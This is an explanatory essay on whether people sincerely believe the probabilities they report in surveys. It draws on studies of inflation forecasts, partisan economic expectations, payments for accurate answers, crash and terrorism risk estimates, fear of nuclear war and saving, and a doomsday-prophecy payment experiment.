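- Investment A paid $550 a year later if inflation was zero, and $50 less for each percentage point of inflation, down to $50 at 10% or more. It paid $600 if prices fell by 1% or more.
- Investment B paid a fixed amount, which was $100 in the first choice and rose by $50 each time to $550 in the tenth. (Half of the respondents saw the amounts in the reverse order.)

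Someone who expects 4% inflation expects A to pay $350. If she cares only about the average payoff, she should choose A in the first five choices, where B pays less than $350. In the sixth, the two are equal, and from the seventh she should choose B. Someone who expects 8% should switch to B much earlier, because she expects A to pay only $150.

The researchers picked two people at random after each survey and paid them for one of their ten choices. About 700 people took part, so the stakes were worth less than $2 per person on average, though respondents didn't know the exact odds. This gave them only a little more reason to answer carefully than they would have in an ordinary survey.

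About nine in ten of those who completed the task switched at most once from A to B, as someone choosing consistently should. People who expected higher inflation tended to switch earlier. Those who always took the fixed payment had forecast average inflation of 9.3% in the first survey and 10.2% in the second.

A wish to appear consistent does not seem to explain these results. If people had simply looked up their forecast in the payoff table and chosen to match, nearly everyone would have switched exactly where their forecast implied, but only 32% did so in the first survey and 41% in the second. The others mostly departed from it in ways that fitted their attitude to risk. People who described themselves as cautious with money moved to the fixed payment sooner, especially if they were less sure about inflation.

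### Changing one's mind and one's choices

A stricter test follows the same person over time. Someone who raises her forecast between the two surveys should switch to the fixed payment earlier in the second one, and someone who lowers it should switch later. Armantier and colleagues could check this for 502 people who switched at most once in each survey.

About 80% of them passed, including people who changed their forecast and their choices very little or not at all, whom the researchers didn't count as inconsistent. The other 20% moved in the wrong direction, or clearly changed their forecast or their choices but not both. If forecasts and choices had been unrelated, about half would probably have failed.

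The researchers then tested whether people adjusted by the right amount. They did this in three steps:

1. They used each person's stated probabilities and choices in the first survey to work out how much risk that person was willing to take.
2. They assumed that this willingness stayed the same, and used the new probabilities from the second survey to predict where the person would now switch.
3. They compared the prediction with what the person did.

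| How close the prediction came | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Exactly right | 41% |
| Within one choice | 64% |
| Within two choices | 79% |

Random choices would have exactly matched the prediction only 16% of the time. The result is impressive for a test that needs four pieces of information from each person to fit together, but more than a third of people still missed the prediction by at least two choices. They may have stated their beliefs badly, made mistakes in the experiment, or become more or less cautious in the meantime.

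People with no education beyond high school were 15 percentage points more likely to fail the test of direction than people with some college or a bachelor's degree. People who got three of six questions on numbers and finance right were 16 points more likely to fail than those who got all six right. People who took longer over the survey also did worse.

The 80% describes people who could handle the task, and the share in the whole population would probably be lower. The sample was older, richer and better educated than average, and the 502 people analysed exclude anyone who skipped key questions or switched back and forth. Those excluded had lower scores on the same six questions.

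Even so, the experiment shows that people can really believe a forecast that turns out to be wrong. The average forecast rose from 4.1% to 4.8% between the surveys, and people switched to the fixed payment earlier, as they should have if they believed their forecasts. Inflation was then 2.9%. Someone who had expected 5% would have preferred a fixed $350 to investment A, which she expected to pay $300. Investment A would have paid $400, so choosing the fixed payment would have cost her $50.

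A defender of the expressive view could reply that gloomy people both forecast high inflation and prefer a safe payment. Gloom could partly explain why people's choices matched their forecasts in direction, but it less easily explains why they adjusted their choices by about the right amount when their forecasts changed.

### Spending and setting prices

The experiment gave people a clear chance to use their forecasts, which everyday life seldom does. People who expect high inflation also differ in many other ways from people who expect low inflation, so comparing the two groups' spending is a poor way to tell whether their forecasts affect what they spend.

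Researchers can avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen people information about inflation. In an earlier experiment of this kind, which Armantier and colleagues summarise, people revised their forecasts in the right direction but not always by the right amount. Women, older people, and people with less income, education or financial knowledge reacted more strongly.

The next step is to see whether people who have changed their forecasts also change their spending. On standard theory, someone who expects prices to rise faster should buy sooner, as long as interest rates don't rise to match. But when Coibion, Georgarakos, Gorodnichenko and van Rooij ran such an experiment with Dutch households, those whose inflation forecasts rose cut their spending on durable goods sharply. The effect on other spending was too imprecise to show a clear direction. A study of German households by D'Acunto,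 Hoang and Weber found the reaction that theory predicts. After the government announced a future rise in sales tax, Germans became more willing to buy durable goods before it took effect. (This was a comparison with households in other countries, not a randomised experiment.)

The two results need not conflict. The Germans knew that a tax would raise prices after a set date, which is a good reason to buy early. The Dutch households also became more pessimistic about what their incomes would buy, and a family that expects to be poorer has reason to put off buying a new car. Both groups may have believed their forecasts and differed only in what they thought inflation would bring. Researchers who expected one reaction could have mistaken the other for insincerity.

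Some very high inflation forecasts seem to have little connection with behaviour. Gautier and colleagues found that more French firms expected inflation above 10% during the surge, and that these firms' forecasts were less closely linked to their decisions on prices, wages and employment. Among firms with more moderate forecasts, the link stayed about as strong as before. A manager who says 15% may mean only that inflation will be bad, and may set prices as if the figure were much lower.

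## Separating belief from party loyalty and mood

A Republican who said in 2024 that prices would soar may have believed it, or may only have been expressing a low opinion of President Biden. Researchers can't tell which from one answer, but they have learned more by seeing whether answers change when there is a new president or when people are offered money for being right.

### When the White House changes hands

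Jobs, prices and wages barely change overnight after a presidential election. If the winning party's supporters turn optimistic about the economy and the losing party's supporters turn pessimistic, party loyalty is almost certainly the reason. Researchers can then check whether the new optimists spend more and the new pessimists spend less, as we might expect if they believe what they say.

Kamdar and Ray (2024), in *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, found that people's answers in the Michigan Survey of Consumers about the economy and their own finances mostly reflect their position on a single scale from pessimism to optimism, which they call *sentiment*. A person's position is usually stable, even through large economic shocks and midterm elections. But when the White House changes party, optimists tend to become pessimists and vice versa. They switch immediately after the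 election result, before the new president has done anything. In recent years party alone has explained about a third of the differences in sentiment between people, up from about a tenth in the mid-2000s.

Other evidence suggests a smaller change. *Partisanship, Economic Assessments, and Presidential Accountability* (2022) reports that individuals' views of the economy were largely stable over time, and that a change of president had a clear but modest effect on them.

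A reversal doesn't prove that people are insincere. As soon as a tax-cutting candidate wins, someone who thinks tax cuts create jobs has good reason to become more optimistic, and someone who thinks they ruin the public finances has good reason to become more pessimistic, even though they can't both be right.

### Spending after elections

*Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, 2023) found large partisan shifts in expectations after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but no effect on household spending in administrative data. The same economists' earlier paper, *Government Economic Policy Sentiments and Consumption*, compared counties that leaned towards the losing party with other counties and estimated only a very small effect on spending.

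Gerber and Huber had reached the opposite conclusion in 2009. Using quarterly taxable sales, they found that spending after an election depended on a county's political leaning. But McGrath (2017), in *Economic Behavior and the Partisan Perceptual Screen*, reanalysed their data and found that the result depended on Texas alone in 1996, a year when the sitting president was re-elected. McGrath also found no effect in data from two more elections.

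Kamdar and Ray have better data on the timing of purchases. They used a panel of about 60,000 households that scan what they buy, mostly food and other everyday goods, and matched it to the 2016 vote in about 17,000 zip codes. In the weeks after the election, spending rose by about 0.05% more for each percentage point of Trump's margin over Clinton. Spending in a zip code that Trump won by 50 points would have risen by about 5% relative to one that Clinton won by 50 points.

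That effect is surprisingly large, about as big as the fall in grocery spending among Australians who became unemployed after seeing no risk of it. Kamdar and Ray's other estimates vary widely. The same comparison gives an average effect of 4.0% when they use 2014 and 2015 to allow for seasonal patterns, 1.8% when they use only 2015, and 1.3% when they use 2016 alone. With both earlier years included, the effect is 12.1% in California and 1.7% in Texas. All are positive, but some are hard to distinguish from zero.

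For the 2020 election, Kamdar and Ray could match purchases to each person's party. Republicans' spending fell relative to Democrats' after Biden won, but the evidence was weaker than for 2016. The pandemic had already caused the two groups' spending to diverge, so the election's effect is hard to isolate.

| Study | Measure of party | Measure of spending | Effect of the election |
|---|---|---|---|
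| Gerber and Huber | County's politics | Quarterly taxable sales | Yes, but not without Texas in 1996 |
| Mian and colleagues, 2008 and 2016 | Area of residence | Administrative data | None found |
| Kamdar and Ray, 2016 | Zip code's vote | Weekly scanned purchases | About 1 to 5% between opposite zip codes |
| Kamdar and Ray, 2020 | Person's own party | Individual purchases | Weaker evidence of an effect |

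Studies that compare places can easily miss a small effect, because every place contains supporters of both parties. Suppose each supporter of the winner spends 1% more after the election and each supporter of the loser spends 1% less. Spending would then rise by 0.2% in a county that voted 60–40 for the winner and fall by 0.2% in one that voted 60–40 for the loser. The counties would differ by only 0.4%, although the two kinds of voter differ by 2%. Zip codes are smaller and often more one-sided. Two that split 75–25 in opposite directions would differ by 1%.

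Mian and colleagues' result therefore makes a large change in spending unlikely but does not rule out a small one, which would be consistent with Kamdar and Ray's lower estimates. In Australia, Gillitzer and Prasad found that elections changed both what people said about the economy and how many cars they bought, so spending may follow sentiment more closely in some countries or for some goods.

### The economy and one's own job

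One explanation for the weak effect on spending is that people's hopes and fears for the country have little to do with their own budgets. Wang, Koh and Monninger (2026) tested this across the 12 US presidential elections from 1980 to 2024 in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, a Bank of Canada working paper. They paired questions about the whole economy, such as the chance that national unemployment will rise, with questions about the respondent's own situation, such as the chance of losing their job.

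The table shows how the answers of the winner's supporters changed after the last three elections, compared with those of the loser's supporters, in the Survey of Consumer Expectations:

| Election | Chance that national unemployment will rise | Expected inflation | Chance of losing one's own job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −7.4 points | −0.4 points | No clear change |
| 2020 | −7.7 points | −1.3 points | No clear change |
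| 2024 | −11.2 points | −1.4 points | Weak evidence of a change |

The Michigan survey showed a similar contrast over the longer period. Views of the national economy diverged sharply by party in the 1980s and again after 2016, while expectations of household income in dollars never suddenly switched. Expectations of *real* income (income adjusted for inflation) did switch, but that question isn't only about the household, because people also have to forecast national prices to answer it.

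The study's main weakness is that neither survey recorded party throughout the period, so Wang and colleagues guessed it from characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. Only 56.7% of the guesses they could check in the Michigan survey were right. If the two parties were equally large and the guesses equally accurate for both, a true 10-point gap between the parties would appear as 1.3 points. The study could therefore have missed a real partisan shift in fears of job loss. But wrong guesses shrink every gap by the same proportion, so they can't explain why the same people's answers swung on national unemployment but barely changed on their own jobs.

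In the Survey of Consumer Expectations, spending by the two parties' supporters did not diverge around the 2016 or 2020 election. Wang and colleagues simulated households that treated their forecast of national unemployment as their own risk of losing a job. These households changed their spending far more than real ones did. When the simulation used people's stated chances of losing their own jobs, the changes in spending were modest, as in the survey.

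On this reading, people can sincerely hold a view of the economy and still not apply it to their own budget. If national unemployment rises from 4% to 5%, about one more worker in 100 is out of work. Someone who becomes 10 percentage points more confident that this will happen has reason to raise their estimate of an average worker's risk of unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points. That change is so small that even a sincere person would hardly cut their grocery spending in response.

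But the expressive view predicts the same pattern. People who use questions about the country to show support for their party would also answer questions about their own jobs more soberly, and would not change their spending.

Investment is a better test because the value of shares depends on the whole economy. Wang and colleagues cite work by Meeuwis and others showing that partisan differences in belief do carry over into stock investments. Some people therefore seem to believe their national forecasts enough to risk money on them.

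Mood is harder to separate from belief than party is. Kamdar and Ray's single scale suggests that general optimism affects answers about both the country and the household. Wang and colleagues found that people whose stated chance of losing their own job was 10 points higher put the chance of rising national unemployment about 2.4 points higher. The researchers think people judge the economy by what is happening to them, but gloom could raise both answers. If gloom were the whole explanation, people who doubted that they could find a new job should also have expected more unemployment, but they did not.

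Self-interest may also help explain why supporters of the winning party become optimistic. People who expected new tax and benefit policies to help their own household also tended to expect lower unemployment and inflation. They may have assumed too quickly that what was good for them was good for the country, but they would then have misjudged the economy while still reporting what they believed.

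### Paying for correct answers

Partisans disagree even about facts that anyone can look up. When asked what had happened to the budget deficit under President Clinton, 39% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said it had decreased. It had fallen from $255 billion to $22 billion in four years.

In 2015, two teams of political scientists published experiments that offered people money for correct answers to questions like this. Bullock and co-authors found that payment reduced the party gap and described the unpaid answers as partisan "cheerleading". Prior, Sood and Khanna also thought that some people misreport what they know, but suggested that unpaid answers might also be more partisan because people more easily remember facts that suit their party, or because they draw convenient conclusions from what they remember.

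Matthew Graham later pooled the raw data from 44 American studies for *Partisan Expressive Responding* (2026), a review summarised by PoliSciData. Without treatment, the average gap between the parties' answers was 19% of the answer scale. Treatments meant to reduce partisan answering, such as payments or requests to answer honestly, cut it to about 14%. Payment alone cut the gap by about a third. Most of the partisan disagreement therefore remained, even though researchers had mostly chosen questions where they suspected bias.

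A smaller gap doesn't tell us what people believed to begin with. Suppose a Republican in 2024 forecasts 7% inflation when nobody pays her for accuracy, and 3% when somebody does. This could happen for several reasons:

- She believed 3% all along and said 7% to criticise Biden.
- She had no figure in mind and reasoned that a bad president must mean high inflation. When offered money, she tried harder and thought about her actual shopping bills.
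- She looked up a professional forecast.
- She still believes that prices will rise by 7%, but expects the official figure to be 3%, and the payment depends on the official figure.

She was misreporting a belief only in the first case. In the second, her unpaid answer may predict her vote better than her paid one, because she won't be paid to think carefully when she votes. Payment may also not remove all the cheerleading, because some people may enjoy criticising a president more than they want a few dollars. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, likewise concluded that party gaps often don't reflect sincere differences in belief, but that their cause is hard to determine.

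Some people do misreport what they believe. Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Trump's was plainly smaller, yet about 15% of Republicans picked it, compared with 4% of Democrats. So many people probably didn't misread the photographs.

But people can sincerely believe a false partisan claim. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tested whether people who said that fraud decided the 2020 election believed it. They encouraged some people to be honest, let some express related feelings first, and offered bets on predictions that believers in the fraud had made. They also ran a *list experiment*, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell whether they endorsed the sensitive one. None of this made much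 difference. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, although only about half of them were confident.

### The inflation gap of 2025

Binder, Couture and Smit found that after Trump returned to office in January 2025, Republicans expected much lower inflation than Democrats did. When the researchers asked people open-ended questions about what would affect inflation, the most prominent answers were tariffs and Trump himself. Tariffs are an ordinary economic reason to expect higher prices, but someone who names only the president may be forecasting inflation or expressing an opinion of him.

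The experiment by Rholes and Wabitsch shows how much of the gap depended on payment. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024, under Biden, and about 1,000 in March 2025, under Trump. Roughly half of the second group had also taken part in the first survey. These were the forecasts for inflation over the following year:

| | Democrats: mean | Democrats: median | Republicans: mean | Republicans: median |
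|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, unpaid | 2.1% | 2.0% | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| September 2024, paid for accuracy | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| March 2025, unpaid | 14.9% | 5.0% | −1.6% | 1.8% |
| March 2025, paid for accuracy | 6.3% | 4.0% | −0.6% | 2.0% |

Extreme answers produced most of the gap between the parties' mean expectations in March 2025, when Democrats on average expected prices to rise sharply and Republicans expected them to fall. Without payment, the means differed by 16.5 percentage points and the medians by 3.2. With payment, the differences were 6.9 and 2.0 points.

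Rholes and Wabitsch's headline figure, a reduction of about 70%, also gives a lot of weight to extreme answers. In effect, they ranked each party's forecasts from lowest to highest and averaged the gap between forecasts at the same position in the two rankings. In March 2025 the average gap was 18.2 points without payment and 6.1 points with it. Payment changed the forecasts of the typical Democrat and the typical Republican much less.

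They conclude that most of the disagreement was *cheap talk*, meaning answers people give because they lose nothing by being inaccurate. Payment had the largest effect on supporters of whichever party was out of power, which fits that conclusion. But in September 2024 it also cut independents' mean forecast from 8.4% to 3.4%, about as large a fall as among Republicans. Some independents may have wanted to criticise Biden, but they have no party to support, so payment probably also discouraged careless answers.

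*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a similar test that Graham ran in April and May 2025, with a different result. More than 2,800 people predicted the next official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation, and some could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a drop small enough to be due to chance. People who could earn the bonus spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, so they did try harder. When Graham counted only whether people expected things to improve, stay the same or get worse, payment made no difference to the gap.

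The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because they differed in payment size, the questions asked and how far ahead people had to forecast. Both are consistent with payment making people's forecasts less extreme but seldom changing which party expects the worse outcome. In spring 2025, Democrats probably did expect higher inflation than Republicans did. Judging by the paid medians, the typical difference was about 2 percentage points, whereas the gap between the unpaid means was eight times as large.

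### Testing an answer for party loyalty

These studies suggest a procedure for judging a forecast about the whole country. Take a survey that asks for the percent chance of a recession next year:

1. **Look for reversals.** Ask the same people before and after the White House changes party. If Democrats and Republicans swap places, much of the answer depends on who is president, whether or not people mean it. If independents move as much as one of the parties, something other than loyalty is probably at work too. If nobody moves, party loyalty is an unlikely explanation, but a lasting gloomy mood is still possible.
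2. **Compare the general question with a personal one.** Ask the same people for the percent chance that they will lose their own job. If only the recession answers swing with the election, use the job answers to predict how households will spend. Choose a personal question that people can answer without forecasting the national economy, which rules out real income.
3. **Compare words with costly acts.** Before looking at any data, work out what a sincere person would do. Someone who raises the chance of a recession by 10 points has little reason to buy less food, but may have reason to move some savings out of shares. If the people who become more pessimistic also sell shares, they probably believe at least part of what they say. A bet or a payment for accuracy can then show how much their numbers change when mistakes are costly.

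## Checking answers about crashes, attacks, world war and the end of the world

Recessions and elections happen often enough for researchers to compare many forecasts with many outcomes. Stock-market crashes and large terrorist attacks are rarer, and a nuclear world war and the end of the world have never happened. Researchers have to check answers about these last two almost entirely against what people do.

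### Stock-market crashes

The economist Robert Shiller has surveyed American investors since 1989. He asks them the percent chance of a catastrophic crash within six months, like those of October 28, 1929, when shares fell 12.8% in a day, or October 19, 1987, when they fell 22.6%. *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (Kim 2016) reports that the average answer between 1989 and 2015 was 19% and the median was 10%. The historical rate was 1.7%, based on two such crashes in the 120 half-years from 1929 to 1988.

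Two crashes are too few to establish the true frequency, but the answers look far too high on any reasonable estimate. No one-day fall that large happened between 1989 and 2015. If the chance had been 10% in every half-year, the probability of no crash in those 26 years would have been about 1 in 240. The respondents were wealthy individuals and professional investors, so ignorance about shares can't explain the error.

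Part of the gap may come from the wording. The question doesn't say that the fall has to happen in one day, so someone thinking of a slump lasting months, as in 2008, could reasonably give a higher figure. But *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (2024), a follow-up by the same economists, compared 16,214 answers with the chance of a fall of 15% or more over six months. The economists worked out that chance from the prices of options, which investors buy as protection against falling shares. The investors' answers were still much higher.

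Investors give higher chances of a crash when share prices are volatile and after sharp falls. Those who had recently had a moderate earthquake nearby, which had nothing to do with shares, also gave higher chances. Kim explains this by *availability*, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Newspapers may add to the effect, since gloomy articles went with higher answers after the market had fallen, while cheerful articles made no difference.

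The follow-up emphasizes emotion more. The economists used a language model to rate the feelings in investors' written survey comments. When the comments were more negative, the part of the answer that option prices could not explain was higher. Whichever explanation is right, an earthquake is not evidence about share prices, so some of what these investors reported was not a considered view of the market.

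Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2016), in *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys*, found that less money flowed into mutual funds when people surveyed gave higher chances of a crash. This is weak evidence that people meant their answers, because the same bad news could have frightened them and driven other investors out of the market.

### Terrorist attacks

In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, surveyed 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. People gave the percent chance that they would be hurt in a terrorist attack within 12 months. (The last column is calculated from the other figures.)

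| Where people lived | Mean | Median | Share who said 50% | Mean of all other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 miles of the World Trade Center | 31% | 31% | 44% | about 16% |
| Farther away | 20% | 10% | 20% | about 12% |

The United States had no major attack in the following year. Jennifer Lerner, one of the researchers, said the 20% figure would have been accurate only if the country had a September 11 "every day and then some" (Vedantam, 2003, *More Afraid Than We Should Be*). Fischhoff and colleagues suspect that many people who answered 50% meant "I don't know" or did not want to think about the question. But even without any of the 50% answers, the averages are 12 to 16%, thousands of times the risk that one more attack on the same scale would have posed to the average American.

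The researchers also deliberately stirred up people's emotions before asking them to estimate probabilities. Each person wrote about what made them angry, afraid or sad about the attacks, then saw a picture and heard a recording chosen to strengthen that emotion. The averages may therefore be higher than an ordinary poll would have found, although anyone watching the news in November 2001 was going through something similar.

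*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, by Lerner and colleagues, reports that fear raised people's risk estimates and anger lowered them. The researchers assigned the emotions at random, so this is some of the most direct evidence that feelings change stated probabilities. Fear also made people plan more precautions, and anger made them plan fewer. If frightened people had only been expressing their fear when they gave a number, their plans might not have changed. So fear may have changed what they believed, at least for the length of the survey.

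The effect of distance also suggests that the answers reflected beliefs about terrorism and not just mood. People near New York gave higher chances for terror-related events than people farther away, but not for catching flu, being a victim of other violent crime or dying from any cause. They didn't report stronger emotions either. The effect appeared only among certain groups, including men and Republicans. Since no attack followed, nobody can tell whether people near New York were right to see more danger.

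On average, people put their own chance of being directly affected by an attack at 20% and the "average American's" chance at 48%. In a representative sample the two averages should be the same, because the average American's risk is the average of everyone's own risk. Most respondents apparently thought they were safer than most people. The question about the country got the more extreme answer, much as elections change people's forecasts for the national economy more than their fears for their own jobs.

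About two-thirds of the sample answered again at the end of 2002. Their estimates had fallen a lot, and they remembered giving lower estimates in 2001 than they actually had. Researchers therefore have to record people's estimates at the time, because they can't find out later how worried people were.

Many Americans did change their behaviour after the attacks. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer examined road deaths in the following three months. He estimated that more people died because they drove to avoid flying than died as passengers on the four hijacked planes. Some people may have driven to avoid queues and cancelled flights, and nobody had asked these travellers for probabilities. But if fear was the main reason, people drove long distances because of a risk they greatly overestimated.

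### When a higher estimate leads to less caution

People who see more danger can take less care. In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Akesson and colleagues report an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, most of whom greatly overestimated how contagious the virus was. The researchers changed participants' beliefs by showing some a high expert estimate and others a low one. The more contagious people thought the virus was, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others, which the researchers called the *fatalism effect*.

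Fatalism of this kind can be perfectly logical. Suppose someone is deciding whether to cut her outings from ten to five, and that every outing carries the same chance of infection:

| Chance of infection per outing | Infected after ten outings | Infected after five outings | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 5% | 40% | 23% | 17 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

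If she thinks the chance is 5%, staying at home more often is well worth it. If she thinks it is 50%, she will almost certainly catch the virus either way and might as well go out. Precautions help most when the risk is moderate, so the people who take the fewest may include both those who see hardly any risk and those who see the most.

This makes it harder to use behaviour to test whether people mean the probabilities they state. If researchers find no link between stated risk and precautions, the answers may be insincere, or the people who stated the highest risks may have given up. To tell which, researchers also need to ask how much people think a precaution would help.

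### Saving for a future that may not come

Nuclear war is the closest precedent for a catastrophe that could kill most survey respondents. Throughout the 1980s, Gallup's partner organisations in up to 33 countries asked people to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. In 1986, 49% of Americans put it at 50% or higher, compared with 20% of Britons, 18% of West Germans and 15% of Japanese. No world war came, but a single outcome shared by all these countries is weak evidence of whose estimates were right.

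In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1988), the economist Joel Slemrod looked for signs of these fears in how much people saved. People have less reason to save if they may die before spending the money and their heirs may die with them. Slemrod compared the share of people who put the chance of world war at 50% or more with the net private saving rate, which is the share of private income that households and firms save. He used averages for 1981 to 1984 from 20 rich countries.

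Some of the countries fit the idea well. In the United States, 54.5% of people were fearful by this measure and the saving rate was 9.6%, while in Greece 18.2% were fearful and the rate was 18.9%. Others don't fit at all, such as Sweden, which had fewer fearful people than most of the other countries but the lowest saving rate, at 9.5%.

Slemrod then adjusted for income growth, the age structure of the population, public pensions and how many older men still worked. After that, countries where the share of fearful people was 10 percentage points higher had saving rates 4.1 percentage points lower on average. This is a large effect, since most of the countries saved between 10 and 20% of their income.

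It also depends on how much each country counts. In his main analysis, Slemrod weighted countries by the square root of their population, which gave the United States about 25 times the weight of Luxembourg. He also tried other weights:

| Weight given to each country | Change in saving rate for 10 more fearful people in 100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of population | −4.1 points | 0.5 |
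| Square root of population, without the US | −4.3 points | 1.0 |
| Population | −4.4 points | Below 0.5 |
| All countries equal | −2.2 points | 2.0 |

With equal weights, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2, so the result could easily be due to chance. Slemrod argues for the weights on the grounds that a large country's saving rate averages over more households and so contains less random noise. But countries save different amounts mainly because of their pensions, taxes, banks and accounting rules, and averaging over more households doesn't remove those differences. On the other hand, with equal weights Luxembourg counts as much as any other country, and its reported saving rate of 34.5% was far above the rest. These data don't show which result is closer to the truth.

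Twenty countries are also very few for an equation with six explanatory factors and a constant. When Slemrod left out fear of war, none of the other factors had a clear effect on saving, although several had in earlier research. This makes the equation an unreliable basis for measuring the effect of fear of war.

Slemrod's 50% threshold also counts people as fearful even if they chose the midpoint only because they had no idea. He reached the same conclusions when he used each country's average stated chance instead, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the result. People in different countries may also have understood the question differently. More than 60% of Americans expected a world war to be nuclear, but people elsewhere may have imagined a war that they could survive.

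A later change in opinion casts more doubt on the size of the effect. The share of Americans who put the chance of world war at 50% or more fell from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. If fear lowered saving as much as Slemrod's main estimate implies, this drop should have raised the American saving rate by more than 9 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The saving rate did not rise by anything close to that amount. Other forces could have pushed saving down at the same time, but they would have had to be very large.

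Slemrod's earlier paper, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), compared American saving from 1948 to 1979 with the Doomsday Clock, on which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* show how near they think the world is to nuclear war. A move from twelve minutes to midnight to two minutes went with a saving rate about 1.7 percentage points lower, against an average of about 10%. That is a more believable size, but the clock reflects the editors' views rather than the public's, and it moved only eight times in those 32 years. Slemrod did not regard the tests as conclusive.

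Data on individuals avoid many of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. Fear of war was also related to changes in how much people saved and to their plans for future saving. These links remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

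This is better evidence of sincerity than the comparison of countries, because it links each person's answer to their own finances. But it is still a correlation, and it may have other explanations. People who live from day to day may save little and also take a dark view of the world, and no survey can measure every such trait. People who have saved nothing may also use the prospect of war as an excuse. An earlier study by Russett and Lackey, which Slemrod describes, found no consistent link between fear of war and saving across several advanced countries, but among individual Americans who saved at all, those who feared nuclear war saved less.

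### Expecting nuclear war and doing nothing

Most other behaviour gave little sign that people expected a nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most people seldom worried about it. Most told pollsters that they supported a freeze on nuclear weapons but did nothing else, such as write to politicians, sign petitions, or join or give money to campaigns.

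Fiske compares this with a cancer patient who has a one in three chance of dying and carries on with her normal life. Some would call her brave and others would say she was in denial. A defender of the expressive view would add that the patient believes her diagnosis, whereas people who tell a pollster "one in three" may never have thought about the figure before.

But Fiske also found that two small groups did act, and what they did depended on what they thought could be done:

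| Group | Can people prevent nuclear war? | Can people survive it? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Little sign that they thought so | No | Almost nothing |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Wrote to politicians, gave money |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Built shelters, stored food and water |

Activists and survivalists also thought about nuclear war far more often than other people did. Studies had conflicting results on whether activists considered war more likely than other people did. So someone's stated probability of war alone would not have been a good predictor of whether they would join a protest, dig a shelter or stay at home.

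Beliefs about what can be done would also explain why fear of war might affect saving but not politics. People who join a campaign have to believe that it could change what governments do, while those who spend their savings on a holiday only have to believe that they may not live to spend them later. One study in Fiske's review described "hedonists", who gave a high chance of nuclear war and thought this justified enjoying life now. It also described "altruistic fatalists", who thought that war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it, and felt they should do good in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. People in both groups could sincerely believe what they said about war and still behave quite differently from each other.

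*The Day After*, a television film broadcast in November 1983, showed Americans the aftermath of a nuclear war in detail. Afterwards people thought about nuclear war more, some worried more, and they became more pessimistic about their chances of surviving one. But their estimates of how likely a war was did not change. If those estimates had simply reflected dread, they should have risen after the film.

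Lerner and colleagues, by contrast, found that fear raised people's estimates of the risk of terrorism. Timing may explain the difference, because they asked for probabilities within minutes of frightening people, whereas some of the film studies waited days or months. Americans may also have had a settled opinion about nuclear war after living with the threat for almost forty years, while large terrorist attacks at home were new to them. If the second explanation is right, mood affects people's estimates most when they have had little time to form a view.

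### Money before and after doomsday

Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting the end of the world, so Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered people a choice between a payment before the predicted date and a payment after it. Someone who is sure the world will end in the meantime should take the earlier payment, however small.

Harold Camping, president of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, had calculated from the Bible that on May 21, 2011, God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to five months of earthquakes and chaos, until the destruction of the world on October 21. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the prophecy. Anyone who believed it would expect money to be worthless after May 21, whether they were saved or not.

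On Sunday, May 8, and Sunday, May 15, the researchers set up a table outside a Bible class that Camping taught in California. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists at a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Judgment Day but believe nobody can know the date. Excluding four people left 23 Family Radio followers and 29 Adventists.

The experiment had three steps:

1. Each person saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount that they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day.
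2. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. Some people had a 50% chance of this and others only a 6% chance.
3. If the choice counted, the researchers drew a ball. A person who had circled its amount got a cheque for that sum dated four weeks later, and anyone else got a cheque for $5 that they could cash at once.

The circles determined which of the two payments people got but not the size of either, so people did best by circling exactly the amounts they preferred to $5. They chose in private.

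The typical Adventist was willing to wait for $7 or more. Of the 23 Family Radio followers, 22 preferred $5 now to any amount the researchers could offer, and the other wanted at least $200 to wait.

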